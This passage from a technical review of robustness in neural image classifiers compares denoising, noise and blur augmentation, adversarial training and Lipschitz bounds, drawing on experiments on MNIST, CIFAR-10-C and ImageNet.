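1. For each first-layer unit, compute how much $\log p^*(h)$ would rise if the value that the other units predict replaced the unit's own activity. If the rise exceeds a threshold, mark the unit as unreliable.
2. Hold the other units fixed and resample the unreliable ones from the extra machine, which gives a repaired pattern $g$.
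3. Reconstruct an image $\hat v$ from $g$, and multiply each input pixel by $u_i = 1-|v_i-\hat v_i|$. A white speck where the reconstruction is black gets a factor near zero.
4. Recompute each unit's activity from the weakened pixels and average it with its value in $g$. The more the pixels in its patch agree with the reconstruction, the more weight the recomputed activity gets.

Ten rounds of this, with a falling threshold, cut the error under random noise from 65.50% to 3.83%. The method probably works even though noise reaches nearly every patch because step 3 weakens pixels one at a time, and the digit is still visible between the specks. On clean digits, the method made five extra errors in 10,000. Tang and Eliasmith attribute these errors to the extra machine, which models all ten digits together, so a more probable pattern may belong to a different digit.

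Blocks remained hard, at 19.09%. When the experimenters told the algorithm which region the block covered, the error fell to 10%, so about half of the remaining errors came from failing to locate the block. Tang, Salakhutdinov and Hinton, in *Robust Boltzmann Machines for Recognition and Denoising*, addressed this by learning the shape of the damage. Their model gives each pixel an observed value $\tilde v_i$, an unknown clean value $v_i$ and a switch $s_i$, and its energy includes the term

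$$\frac{\gamma_i^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\, s_i\,(v_i-\tilde v_i)^2 .$$

A large difference between a pixel's clean and observed values is very improbable when its switch is on. If the switch is off, the model does not penalise the difference and fills in the pixel from what it has learned about clean images. A separate restricted Boltzmann machine models which switches tend to be off together, such as those for pixels covered by sunglasses.

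On photographs of 114 people, the model recognised 84.5% of faces with sunglasses and 80.7% of faces with scarves, compared with 61.7% and 32.9% for a standard Boltzmann machine. But Tang and colleagues fitted one model to images with sunglasses and another to images with scarves, so each was trained on the type of corruption it was tested on, whereas the clean-trained digit networks had not been trained on borders or specks. In a separate face-restoration test, learning the structure of the damage improved the results for blocks by about 2 decibels but made almost no difference for random noise, which has no spatial structure to learn.

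### Training on noisy digits instead

The last two rows of the table show networks that Tang and Eliasmith trained on digits with added noise. Local connections make little difference here. The dense network is only 0.18 points worse than the local one on borders and 1.37 points worse on random noise. When the training images include borders, the margin pixels are no longer always black, so minimising the loss trains the network to ignore them.

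On clean digits, borders and random noise, the denoising network still does better than both, even though it was trained only on clean digits. It does much worse on blocks, with an error rate of 19.09% against 8.39% for the local network trained on noisy digits. Denoising needs some of the input to be intact, so it suits damage that affects only some pixels. Tang leaves rotation, shifts and deformation to future work.

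### What the comparison isolates

Both clean-trained networks went through layer-by-layer pre-training and supervised training, so pre-training cannot explain the difference between them. The difference comes from the restriction on the first layer, which makes the connections both fewer and local. Tang and Eliasmith did not test a network with 49 randomly scattered connections per unit, which would have separated the effect of having fewer connections from the effect of making them local. A calculation can partly replace that test for the border. A unit with 49 scattered connections would have about 13 of them on a two-pixel border, and almost every unit would have at least one there. Sparse connections that were not local would therefore still let the border into the first layer, although each unit would receive less of it.

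Every network in this experiment was pre-trained, so the experiment does not show what pre-training contributes to robustness. The closest it has to a control is Tang's remark that, under random noise and blocks, convolutional networks do about as well as the local network without denoising. Convolutional networks of the time usually learned from labels alone, so this would suggest that local connections matter more than pre-training. But Tang gives no figures, and convolutional networks also differ from the local network in sharing weights and pooling neighbouring outputs.

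Pre-training on clean inputs was not enough for the dense network, which still misclassified two thirds of the digits with a white border. It had learned a probability model of clean digits, under which a digit with a white border is very improbable, but the classifier uses that model only for its starting weights. At test time it computes a label from the pixels without computing how probable the image is.

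Such a check might not be reliable either. Tang notes that a typical restricted Boltzmann machine trained on MNIST gives an all-black image a log probability almost 40 units higher than a typical test digit, though sampling from the machine never produces such an image. A better probability model also did not make a better classifier. Among nine local networks with different patch and layer sizes, the one whose first layer gave test digits the highest probability had the highest error on clean digits, 1.63%.

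### 103 errors or 119

On clean digits, the dense network made 103 errors and the local one made 119. If the two sets of errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about $\sqrt{103+119}\approx 15$, so the difference of 16 is about one standard error. The 95% interval runs from 13 fewer errors for the local network to 45 more. Because both networks classified the same images, they can also be compared with a paired test, which uses only the digits that one network got wrong and the other got right. The difference would be significant on that test if both networks got about 80 or more of the same digits wrong, but the published results do not include this overlap.

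Even a significant paired test would apply only to these two trained networks, because retraining from different random weights gives a different number of errors. *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2010) reports standard deviations of 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points across such runs for other pre-trained MNIST networks. If these networks vary as much, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 10 to 13 errors from chance alone.

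So the difference between 103 and 119 errors is not reliable evidence that local connections reduce accuracy on clean digits. They may still reduce it slightly, since all nine local networks made more errors (116 to 163) than the single dense network. Among the networks trained on noisy digits, though, the local one made fewer errors on clean digits, 161 against 168. Any loss of clean accuracy is tiny beside the 64-point difference on borders. The 14-point difference under random noise is less certain than the size of the test set suggests, because nobody measured how much corrupted accuracy varies between runs. *How Can We Be So Dense?* (2019) also tested networks on noisy MNIST digits and found that clean accuracy did not predict accuracy under noise.

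### Pre-training as a regulariser

Erhan and colleagues asked why pre-training helps on clean data. It might help optimisation by starting supervised training from a point where it can reach a lower training loss. Or it might act as a regulariser, which should lower the test error but, if anything, raise the training loss.

They first tested a simpler explanation, that pre-training just gives the weights a better range of sizes. They pre-trained networks, recorded the distribution of weights in each layer, and started new networks from weights drawn independently from those distributions. With two hidden layers, the average test error was 1.77% from ordinary random weights, 1.69% from weights drawn from the recorded distributions, and 1.37% after pre-training. Most of the benefit therefore came from how the weights relate to one another.

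Several results then supported the regularisation explanation. At the same training loss, pre-trained networks had a lower test loss. Pre-training helped networks with large layers and hurt those with small ones, as expected if it removes flexibility that a small network needs. Ordinary penalties on the weights gave a much smaller gain. An earlier experiment that stopped training early had supported the optimisation explanation, but when Erhan and colleagues ran it to the end, the pre-trained networks had a higher training error and a lower test error.

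They describe the effect as a prior over regions of weight space. Let $R_k$ be the set of starting weights from which training descends to the same minimum, $v_k$ its volume, and $\pi_k$ the probability that pre-training ends in it. Then

$$P(\theta)=\sum_k \mathbf 1[\theta\in R_k]\,\frac{\pi_k}{v_k},$$

and $-\log P(\theta)$ plays the part of a penalty on the weights $\theta$. It is constant within each region, so it exerts no pull during supervised training, but it is large in regions that pre-training rarely reaches. Erhan and colleagues offer this as an illustration, since nobody can compute $\pi_k$ or $v_k$.

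The benefit of pre-training, unlike that of weight decay, did not fade with more data. On a stream of 10 million distorted digits, the best weight penalty was zero, but pre-trained networks kept their advantage. They also had lower training error, as the optimisation explanation predicts. Erhan and colleagues conclude that the early examples steer training into a region of parameter space that it doesn't leave, so the starting point still affects the result however much data follows.

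None of these experiments used corrupted test digits. When Erhan and colleagues call pre-training robust, they mean the results vary little with the random starting weights. Their finding is compatible with the dense network's collapse, because a restriction can favour solutions that work well on new clean digits without limiting the response to a white border. The supervised loss hardly depends on the weights of margin pixels, so a region $R_k$ includes a wide range of values for them, and the prior above favours none of these values over the others.

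### Corruption during pre-training

Denoising autoencoders put corruption into the pre-training task itself. An autoencoder is a network that converts its input into a hidden representation and then reconstructs the input from it. With enough hidden units it could simply copy the input and learn nothing useful. Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008), in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, prevent this by setting a random fraction $\nu$ of the inputs to zero and training the network to restore the original. With $\tilde x$ for the damaged copy of $x$, the hidden layer and the reconstruction are

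$$y=\sigma(W\tilde x+b), \qquad z=\sigma(W'y+b'),$$

and training minimises the difference between $z$ and the undamaged $x$. To fill in a missing pixel, the network has to learn how pixels depend on each other. If clean images lie near a thin surface in the space of all possible images, damage moves them off it and the network learns to move them back. Developers stack these layers as they stack Boltzmann machines, and the supervised stage then uses undamaged inputs.

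Vincent and colleagues compared ordinary and denoising autoencoders on plain MNIST digits and harder versions of them, with 10,000 training images for each version. The denoising autoencoder lowered the test error from 3.46% to 2.80% on plain digits, from 23.00% to 16.68% on digits with patches of photographs behind them, and from 11.28% to 10.38% on digits with random pixels behind them. A deep belief network did better on the random backgrounds, with an error of 6.73%. Tang later reached 4.48% with a locally connected network and the denoising step, after tuning the network's first layer on digits with noisy backgrounds.

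These figures show that a deep belief network can cope with random pixels when its training images contain them, so the 79.83% error in Tang and Eliasmith's experiment is not a limit of the design. They do not measure robustness to corruption absent from the training images, because the training and test images had the same kinds of background.

The two approaches also lead to opposite features. As Vincent and colleagues removed more pixels, the first-layer units became less local and responded to larger structures, because a unit that combines evidence from many pixels depends less on any one of them. A 7×7 patch instead protects a unit by limiting how many pixels can disturb it. Which approach is better depends on the type of corruption. Setting pixels to zero does not change a margin that is already black, so this kind of pre-training includes no examples of white borders and does not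 specifically train the network to ignore them. In *Adaptive Multi-Column Deep Neural Networks with Application to Robust Image Denoising*, Agostinelli, Anderson and Lee (2013) describe the same limit in image-denoising networks. Stacked denoising autoencoders do well on the noise they were trained to remove, but not on other types.

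## Networks trained on one kind of noise and tested on others

Like denoising autoencoders, photograph classifiers trained on one kind of noise can fail on another. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained a network on photographs with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. The network correctly classified 79% of new photographs with this noise, but only 10% of photographs with uniform noise, which brightens or darkens every pixel by a random amount. The two kinds of noise look much alike to a person, yet the network did little better on uniform noise than the 6% expected from guessing.

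### Sixteen categories and twelve distortions

Geirhos and colleagues began by comparing networks with people. ImageNet's categories include more than a hundred breeds of dog that few people can name, so they grouped part of the dataset into 16 everyday categories such as dog, car and chair. In each trial, a person saw an image for 200 milliseconds, then a noise pattern meant to interrupt further visual processing, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on a category. They ran twelve experiments, one for each way of distorting the images, including false colours, low contrast, blur, rotation and uniform noise. Each experiment had three to six participants, and together they comprised 82,880 trials.

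On the same tests, three networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs were about as accurate as people when colours were removed or changed, and less accurate on the other ten distortions. The difference was small at low contrast but large under blur, rotation and uniform noise. Under strong uniform noise, one network, ResNet-152, labelled almost every image "bottle".

To find out whether training could close this gap, Geirhos and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50 from scratch on distorted images, varying the strength of the distortion from none to severe. They added salt-and-pepper noise to the distortions but did not test people on it. The table gives accuracies in per cent at an intermediate strength of each distortion. Chance accuracy is 6.25%.

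| Training images | Colour photographs | Low contrast | Blur | Uniform noise | Salt-and-pepper noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Human observers) | 88.5 | 47.6 | 49.8 | 45.6 | – |
| Colour photographs | 96.7 | 13.1 | 21.1 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Low contrast | 50.0 | 89.4 | 29.9 | 6.9 | 5.8 |
| Blur | 86.1 | 39.8 | 92.6 | 7.3 | 6.2 |
| Uniform noise | 8.1 | 29.0 | 20.6 | 80.3 | 6.2 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 10.4 | 28.6 | 10.4 | 10.2 | 79.4 |
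| Colour and uniform noise | 97.9 | 46.3 | 25.1 | 84.6 | 6.2 |
| All but uniform noise | 95.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 | 11.0 | 78.6 |
| All but salt-and-pepper noise | 95.9 | 88.2 | 90.7 | 71.5 | 13.6 |

A network tested on the same distortion it was trained on is much more accurate than people, for example 80.3% against 45.6% under uniform noise. Training on one distortion sometimes helps with another. For example, training on blurred images raises accuracy on low-contrast images from 13.1% to 39.8%. But no network gets far above chance on a kind of noise missing from its training set, even after training on every other distortion, including the other kind of noise.

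The two networks trained only on noise also fail on ordinary colour photographs. Geirhos and colleagues converted the images to greyscale and cut their contrast to 30% before adding noise, so these networks never trained on a photograph at full contrast. The lack of full-contrast photographs does not explain the failure to transfer between the two kinds of noise, because the network trained on both colour photographs and uniform noise gets 97.9% of colour photographs right and still scores 6.2% under salt-and-pepper noise. Its 84.6% under uniform noise does not show that the colour photographs helped there, because it trained for twice as long as the networks with a single distortion. With the longer training, uniform noise alone gave 89.8%.

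Uniform noise and salt-and-pepper noise have similar strength in the test images. The uniform noise ranges from −0.35 to 0.35 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, so its standard deviation is $0.35/\sqrt{3}\approx0.20$. Salt-and-pepper noise changes a fifth of the pixels by about 0.5, so its standard deviation is about $\sqrt{0.2\times0.5^2}\approx0.22$. Both have a mean close to zero and are independent from pixel to pixel. Training a linear model with squared loss, such as the two-feature classifier, on either kind of noise would therefore amount to adding nearly the same ridge penalty.

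A deep network can instead learn to undo one kind of noise. At 30% contrast, the brightness of the original image lies between 0.35 and 0.65, so every black or white pixel must be noise, and a network could learn to ignore those pixels. That would not help against uniform noise, which changes every pixel. Geirhos and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Leaving out one corruption

Mu and Gilmer (2019) ran a larger test of the same kind on handwritten digits. They assembled 31 corruptions, including noise, blur, fog, rotation and zigzag lines drawn across the digit, and chose 15 for a benchmark, MNIST-C. A small convolutional network trained on clean digits classified 99.2% of clean digits and 91.2% of benchmark digits correctly. Fine-tuning on all 31 corruptions raised the average accuracy on corrupted digits to 98.0%. When they fine-tuned on 30 corruptions and tested on the one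 left out, average accuracy was only 91.7%, compared with 90.4% without any corrupted training images, which amounts to about a seventh fewer errors.

The same test gave very different results on CIFAR-10-C. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) left out each of 13 corruptions in turn and trained on the others at the same severity. Accuracy on the left-out corruption averaged 91.9%, compared with 76.4% for a network trained on clean images. Accuracy on impulse noise, a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise, rose from 54.3% to 90.2%, while accuracy on fog hardly changed, from 90.0% to 90.6%.

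The choice of corruptions probably accounts for much of this difference. The 13 types from CIFAR-10-C include three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur, so a corruption left out of training usually resembles some that were included. Mu and Gilmer picked their 15 to avoid groups of corruptions on which networks perform alike. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie concluded more generally in 2021 that training on altered images helps most with corruptions that resemble the alterations. However, how similar two corruptions look to people is a poor guide to whether training on one will help with the other, as the two kinds of noise in Geirhos and colleagues' experiment show. Yin and colleagues proposed comparing corruptions by their spatial frequencies.

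### Low and high spatial frequencies

The Fourier transform writes an image $X$ as a weighted sum of wave patterns, each a set of parallel light and dark stripes:

$$X=\sum_{i,j} c_{ij}\,U_{ij}.$$

Here $U_{ij}$ is one pattern, scaled so that its squared pixel values sum to 1, and $c_{ij}$ is its weight. Low-frequency patterns have a few broad stripes and make up the image's large light and dark areas, while high-frequency patterns have many narrow stripes and make up edges and fine texture. The energy at each frequency is $c_{ij}^2$. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies.

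A corruption $C$ changes the image by $C(X)-X$, and the same transform splits this change into frequencies. Noise that is independent from pixel to pixel has the same expected energy at every frequency. Photographs have little energy at high frequencies, so the noise obscures those frequencies first. Blur removes fine detail, so the change it makes is mostly at high frequencies.

Fog adds a smooth haze, which is a low-frequency change. Lower contrast is another. Reducing the contrast to a fraction $a$ moves every pixel towards some grey level $g$, so that

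$$C(X)-X=(1-a)(g-X).$$

This is a faint negative of the photograph itself, so its energy lies mostly at low frequencies, as the photograph's does.

Yin and colleagues tested how useful each range of frequencies is by training and testing ImageNet networks on heavily filtered images. A low-pass filter, which keeps only the lowest frequencies, reduced the photographs to blobs of colour. Networks still assigned more than 30% of them to the correct category out of 1,000. A high-pass filter, which keeps only the highest frequencies, left images too faint to see in print until Yin and colleagues amplified them. Networks classified more than 50% of the high-pass images correctly.

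So fine detail that people can barely make out predicts the label well, like feature B in the two-feature classifier.

### How to make a Fourier heat map

A Fourier heat map measures how sensitive a trained network is to each frequency. It takes four steps:

1. Choose one wave pattern $U_{ij}$.
2. Add it to each test image with a fixed strength $v$ and a random sign $r=\pm1$, giving $X+r\,v\,U_{ij}$. Each colour channel gets its own random sign.
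3. Record the network's error rate on these images.
4. Repeat this for every pattern, and plot the error rates as a grid of colours with the lowest frequencies in the centre.

For CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues used a strength of 4. Spread over 32 × 32 pixels, this is a typical change of 4/32 = 0.125 per pixel. The network trained on clean images was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Two other networks, one trained on images with Gaussian noise and one trained adversarially, were far less sensitive to high frequencies and slightly more sensitive to the lowest ones.

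A second test used random noise confined to a band of frequencies, always with the same total energy. The clean-trained network made less than half as many errors as either of the others when the band covered only the lowest frequencies, but far more than either at high frequencies.

### Better under noise, worse in fog

The heat maps suggest that training with Gaussian noise and adversarial training should both help against noise and blur but reduce accuracy in fog and at low contrast. Results on CIFAR-10-C mostly match this prediction. The table gives accuracies in per cent, averaged over the five severities. The last row is for AutoAugment, which applies a varied mixture of image transformations. The mCE is relative to the clean-trained network instead of AlexNet, so the clean-trained network scores 100.

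| Training | Clean | Shot noise | Impulse noise | Glass blur | Fog | Contrast | Average of 15 types | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 96.3 | 67.7 | 54.3 | 56.8 | 90.0 | 82.3 | 77.3 | 100 |
| Gaussian noise | 93.7 | 92.3 | 83.1 | 80.5 | 71.9 | 57.0 | 82.9 | 98 |
| Adversarial | 87.3 | 82.8 | 68.8 | 80.2 | 72.6 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 108 |
| AutoAugment | 96.9 | 78.3 | 85.6 | 76.2 | 94.6 | 95.3 | 86.1 | 64 |

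Adversarial training raises average accuracy by almost four points, yet its mCE is worse than that of ordinary training. The mCE divides a network's errors by the reference network's, so extra errors on easy corruptions count heavily. Under brightness changes, the error rate rose from 5.1% for the clean-trained network to 13.0% after adversarial training, which gives a corruption error of 255.

Adversarial training may seem to have little to do with random noise, but Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, showed how closely the two are related. Take a linear classifier and an image at distance $d$ from its decision boundary. Only the component of the noise that points towards the boundary can cause an error, and this component is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. The error rate under noise is therefore $\mu=\Phi(-d/\sigma)$,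 or equivalently

$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

If Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.1$ causes 1% errors on a CIFAR-10 image, the nearest misclassified image is only 0.23 away, while a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away because the noise adds up over 3,072 pixel values. Ford and colleagues found that real networks come close to this relation between error rate and distance. Moving the decision boundary away from the training images should therefore reduce errors under Gaussian noise, and training on Gaussian noise should move the boundary away. This argument does not cover fog or changes in contrast.

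Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered accuracy on the most severe contrast change in CIFAR-10-C to 55.29%, from 85.66% for a clean-trained network (not the one in the table). Training with Gaussian noise also lowered accuracy on fog and contrast.

Training with noise changes more about a network than the frequencies it uses. To isolate the effect of frequency, Yin and colleagues trained a network without noise but with a low-pass filter in front of it. Its accuracy rose from 56.8% to 87.7% on glass blur, but fell from 90.0% to 81.9% on fog and from 82.3% to 69.2% on contrast, so restricting the frequencies is enough to produce the trade-off. On shot noise, however, the filter raised accuracy only from 67.7% to 74.5%, while training with Gaussian noise raised it to 92.3%. Most of the gain under noise must therefore come from something other than ignoring the highest frequencies.

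Adversarial training helps even less with corruption robustness on other datasets. On MNIST-C, Mu and Gilmer found that three adversarially trained networks made 2.1 to 2.4 times as many errors as a network trained on clean digits. They cite earlier work on one of these networks, which resists small changes by, in effect, rounding each pixel to black or white. This works on MNIST because nearly all pixels are already close to black or white, but it doesn't work against larger changes. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (Saikia, Schmid and Brox, 2021) lists an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with an mCE of 94.0 on ImageNet-C and a clean error of 46.2%, compared with 76.7 and 23.9% for a standard ResNet-50.

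### Noise with the spectrum of fog

Training on low-frequency noise does not necessarily protect a network against fog, even though fog is a low-frequency corruption. Yin and colleagues measured how much energy the fog corruption has at each frequency, then trained a network on "fog noise", which is random noise with the same energy at each frequency. This training made the network less sensitive to low-frequency wave patterns, but it reduced accuracy on the fog corruption itself at every severity.

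| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean images | 96.1 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 90.7 | 74.3 |
| Trained on fog noise | 90.9 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 71.8 | 46.3 |

Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can more easily learn to ignore fine detail (high frequencies) than large shapes (low frequencies), because photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies. In their filtering experiments, accuracy fell much faster when they removed low frequencies than when they removed high ones.

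Another reason may be that energy does not fully describe a corruption. It measures the size of the change at each frequency, but not its sign or how the changes at different frequencies line up. Fog always brightens the image, while fog noise is as likely to darken a region as to brighten it. As in the two-feature example, a constant shift affects a classifier differently from zero-mean noise.

Frequency content also cannot explain the results of the noise experiment by Geirhos and colleagues. Uniform and salt-and-pepper noise both spread their energy almost evenly over all frequencies, but training networks on one barely improved their performance on the other.

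Some low-frequency training does transfer to other corruptions. Saikia and colleagues fine-tuned a network on images with altered contrast, after it had been trained with AugMix, a method that mixes several altered copies of each image. On a 100-category subset of ImageNet, the fine-tuning reduced errors on images with fog, frost or altered brightness. The average error over all corruptions fell from 40.9% to 39.1%, and the clean error stayed at 11.8%. Changing an image's contrast multiplies the weights of all its wave patterns by the same factor, except the one that sets the average brightness, so large shapes survive. Fog noise changes each low-frequency weight at random, which can destroy those shapes. This may be why training on altered contrast helped and training on fog noise did harm.

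Saikia and colleagues also produced the opposite bias with a penalty. They penalised differences between neighbouring values in each output map $F$ of the network's first layer:

$$\lambda\sum_{i,j}\Big(|F_{i,j+1}-F_{i,j}|+|F_{i+1,j}-F_{i,j}|\Big).$$

This total variation penalty discourages first-layer outputs that jump from pixel to pixel, as they do when the input is noisy. Adding it to AugMix training lowered the average error on corrupted images from 40.9% to 35.9%, without any noisy training images. But the error on clean images rose from 11.8% to 14.8%, and accuracy fell on brightness, contrast and fog, much as it does after training on noise.

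Averaging the predictions of two specialised networks reduced this trade-off. One had the penalty and further training on noise and blur, and the other was trained on contrast. The pair had a corrupted error of 25.9% and a clean error of 11.7%. Any pair of networks tends to do better than one, but two identical AugMix networks fine-tuned on noise, blur and contrast together still had a corrupted error of 29.0%, with a clean error of 11.0%.

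### Milder noise

Noise training transfers poorly partly because of how it is done. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, found that training with Gaussian noise transfers surprisingly well to other corruptions if the noise has the right strength. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 already trained on clean ImageNet images, adding noise to half of each batch and leaving the rest clean. They tuned the standard deviation of the noise, choosing from nine values based on the noise in ImageNet-C.

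Each of these choices differs from those in earlier experiments. Geirhos and colleagues trained from scratch with much stronger noise, up to salt-and-pepper noise that replaced 95% of the pixels. Ford and colleagues also trained from scratch, but used a different network and added noise of varying strength to every image. Rusak and colleagues changed all of this at once, so comparing their results with earlier work does not show which change mattered most, although they single out the strength of the noise as crucial.

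Saikia and colleagues report an mCE of 68.3 for Rusak and colleagues' network trained on speckle noise and 76.7 for a standard ResNet-50. The speckle-trained network's clean error is 24.2%, only 0.3 points higher than the standard network's. Rusak and colleagues report that the gains extend beyond the three noise types to the other corruptions. Yin and colleagues' ImageNet results show less transfer. Training with noise of up to 0.4 raised average accuracy on the three noise types from 43.3% to 68.5%, but average accuracy on the nine other types barely changed, from 53.5% to 53.7%. Gains on frosted glass and JPEG compression roughly cancelled losses on fog and contrast.

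Rusak and colleagues then let a second network design the noise. This generator turns Gaussian random numbers into noise of a fixed total size, and trains to make the classifier fail, while the classifier trains to resist it:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_\phi}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\big].$$

Here $\theta$ are the classifier's weights and $\phi$ the generator's. Ordinary adversarial training tailors the attack to each image, but this generator can only choose a distribution $p_\phi$, from which it draws the noise for each pixel independently. Rusak and colleagues also kept using noise from earlier stages of the generator and regularly restarted it from scratch, so that the classifier would not specialise in the generator's latest noise. Training this way lowered errors more than training with Gaussian noise did, including on corruptions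 other than noise. A version of the generator that could correlate neighbouring pixels improved accuracy on snow, which looks similar to the noise it produced.

Varying the strength of the noise is another way to keep a network from specialising. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis (2021), in *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, draw the standard deviation at random between 0 and $\sigma_{\max}$ for each noisy copy. The classification loss uses only the clean image, and an added penalty measures how far the predicted probabilities for the noisy copy differ from those for the clean one. For small noise, the penalty is approximately

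$$\frac{\sigma_{\max}^2}{6}\sum_k p_k(x)\,\big\lVert\nabla_x\log p_k(x)\big\rVert^2,$$

where $p_k(x)$ is the predicted probability of category $k$. The factor of 6 arises because the average of $\sigma^2/2$ over this range is $\sigma_{\max}^2/6$. As in Bishop's expansion, small noise acts as a penalty on the network's sensitivity to its input. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis report gains under weather, blur and digital damage as well as noise, but they got their best results over all corruptions by adding more varied transformations.

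### AutoAugment

Varied transformations also gave the best results in the CIFAR-10-C table above. AutoAugment applies a mixture of transformations, chosen for accuracy on clean data, to the training images. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes because these are also test corruptions. The remaining mixture improved accuracy on 14 of the 15 corruption types in CIFAR-10-C, but accuracy on pixelation fell from 73.2% to 70.7%. On ImageNet, accuracy improved on 11 of the 12 types tested, the exception being zoom blur. Clean accuracy also rose, from 96.3% to 96.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.2% to 77.3% on ImageNet.

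Unlike training on noise, AutoAugment lowered errors on both low-frequency and high-frequency corruptions without raising errors on clean images. Some of the gain may come from training images that resemble the test images. AugMix takes its transformations from AutoAugment, and Saikia and colleagues' list of them includes automatic contrast adjustment and equalisation, which also change an image's contrast. If these remained in the mixture, the 95.3% on contrast does not purely reflect transfer to a new corruption. Under shot noise, AutoAugment reached 78.3%, well below the 92.3% from training on Gaussian noise.

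### Training that begins with blurred images

Raj, Prajaapat and colleagues (2025), in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, steer networks towards low frequencies by blurring the training images instead of adding noise. Their training schedule, called the visual acuity curriculum, imitates the development of babies' vision, which is blurry at birth and sharpens over the first few years. For CIFAR-10, they apply a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 2 pixels to every image in the first 13 passes through the data. The next 27 passes mainly use a blur of 1 pixel, and the last 160 mainly use sharp images.

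The later stages still include some images at the earlier blur levels, in proportion to the length of each stage, so that the network does not forget what it learned from them. In the last 160 passes, 6.5% of the images have the strong blur, 13.5% have the mild blur and 80% are sharp. Over all of training, 36% of the images are blurred.

The table gives error rates in per cent. The corrupted error is a plain average over the 15 corruption types and five severities. ImageNet-100 is a 100-category subset of ImageNet.

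| Dataset and network | Clean error, standard | Clean error, curriculum | Corrupted error, standard | Corrupted error, curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 5.24 | 6.92 | 25.03 | 18.78 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvNeXt | 7.07 | 7.66 | 17.00 | 16.39 |
| ImageNet-100, ResNet-18 | 13.12 | 15.24 | 53.66 | 49.23 |
| ImageNet-100, ResNet-50 | 10.96 | 15.98 | 51.86 | 49.03 |

Error on corrupted images falls and error on clean images rises in every row, but the ratio between the two changes varies a great deal. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the curriculum gives fewer errors overall if more than about 21% of the images in deployment are corrupted. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100, more than 64% would have to be corrupted. The CIFAR-10 figures are averages of three training runs, and the ImageNet-100 figures come from single runs.

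On CIFAR-10, the curriculum reduced errors under noise as well as blur, although none of the training images contained noise. It increased errors under changes in brightness and contrast. Both results fit the frequency explanation. In Geirhos and colleagues' experiment, the network trained on blur scored only 7.3% under uniform noise, but that noise was strong enough to reduce the network trained on clean images to chance.

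Blurring some images throughout training gives most of the benefit of blurring images first. Raj and colleagues tested this in a separate set of runs with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a constant 20% of the images blurred. Error on corrupted images was 24.60% with standard training, 18.02% with constant blur and 17.58% with the curriculum, so constant blur achieved 94% of the curriculum's improvement. Its error on clean images was also lower than the curriculum's, at 6.18% against 6.63%.

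Using blurred images only at the start of training did much worse. After 20 passes with strong blur and 180 with only sharp images, the error on corrupted images was 23.52%, barely better than with standard training. The error on clean images was 20.21%, which Raj and colleagues attribute to the network forgetting what it learned from the blurred images. That error is surprisingly high for a network that spent nine tenths of its training on sharp images, and forgetting blurred images would not obviously make it worse at classifying sharp ones.

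## Weight decay and limits on a network's sensitivity to its input

Training on blurred or noisy images mostly protects a network against similar damage. Limiting the weights instead restricts how much any disturbance can grow between input and output, whether or not the training images contained it. Weight decay does this only indirectly in a deep network. More direct penalties can reduce sensitivity while losing much less accuracy on clean images, although a less sensitive network is not always more accurate on corrupted ones.

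### Singular values and margins

Suppose a disturbance $\delta$ changes a layer's input from $x$ to $x+\delta$. A layer with weight matrix $W$ then changes its output by $W\delta$. The largest singular value of $W$ is the greatest factor by which the matrix can lengthen any vector:

$$s(W)=\max_{\delta\neq 0}\frac{\lVert W\delta\rVert}{\lVert\delta\rVert}.$$

Many networks apply ReLU between layers, a function that replaces negative values with zero. ReLU never moves two values further apart, so it cannot enlarge the disturbance. The factors of successive layers therefore multiply:

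$$\lVert f(x+\delta)-f(x)\rVert \;\le\; s(W_K)\cdots s(W_2)\,s(W_1)\,\lVert\delta\rVert .$$

This product is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input.

A classifier outputs one score per category. Its margin $m$ on an image is the score of the correct category minus the highest other score. A disturbance changes the difference between two scores by at most $\sqrt2\,L\lVert\delta\rVert$, where the $\sqrt2$ allows for one score falling while the other rises. The answer therefore stays correct whenever

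$$\lVert\delta\rVert<\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

This safe radius holds for every disturbance of that length, including ones nobody has thought of, which is in principle what protection against unmodelled corruption requires.

### A three-layer example

Take a network with two inputs, two categories, no biases, and ReLU after the first two layers. Its weight matrices are

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix},\quad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\quad W_3=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

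The largest singular values are 2, 2 and 3, so the bound on the Lipschitz constant is 12. The input (1, 1) becomes (2, 0.5) after the first layer, (1, 1) after the second and (3, 1) after the third. If the first category is correct, the margin is 2 and the safe radius is $2/(\sqrt2\times12)\approx0.12$.

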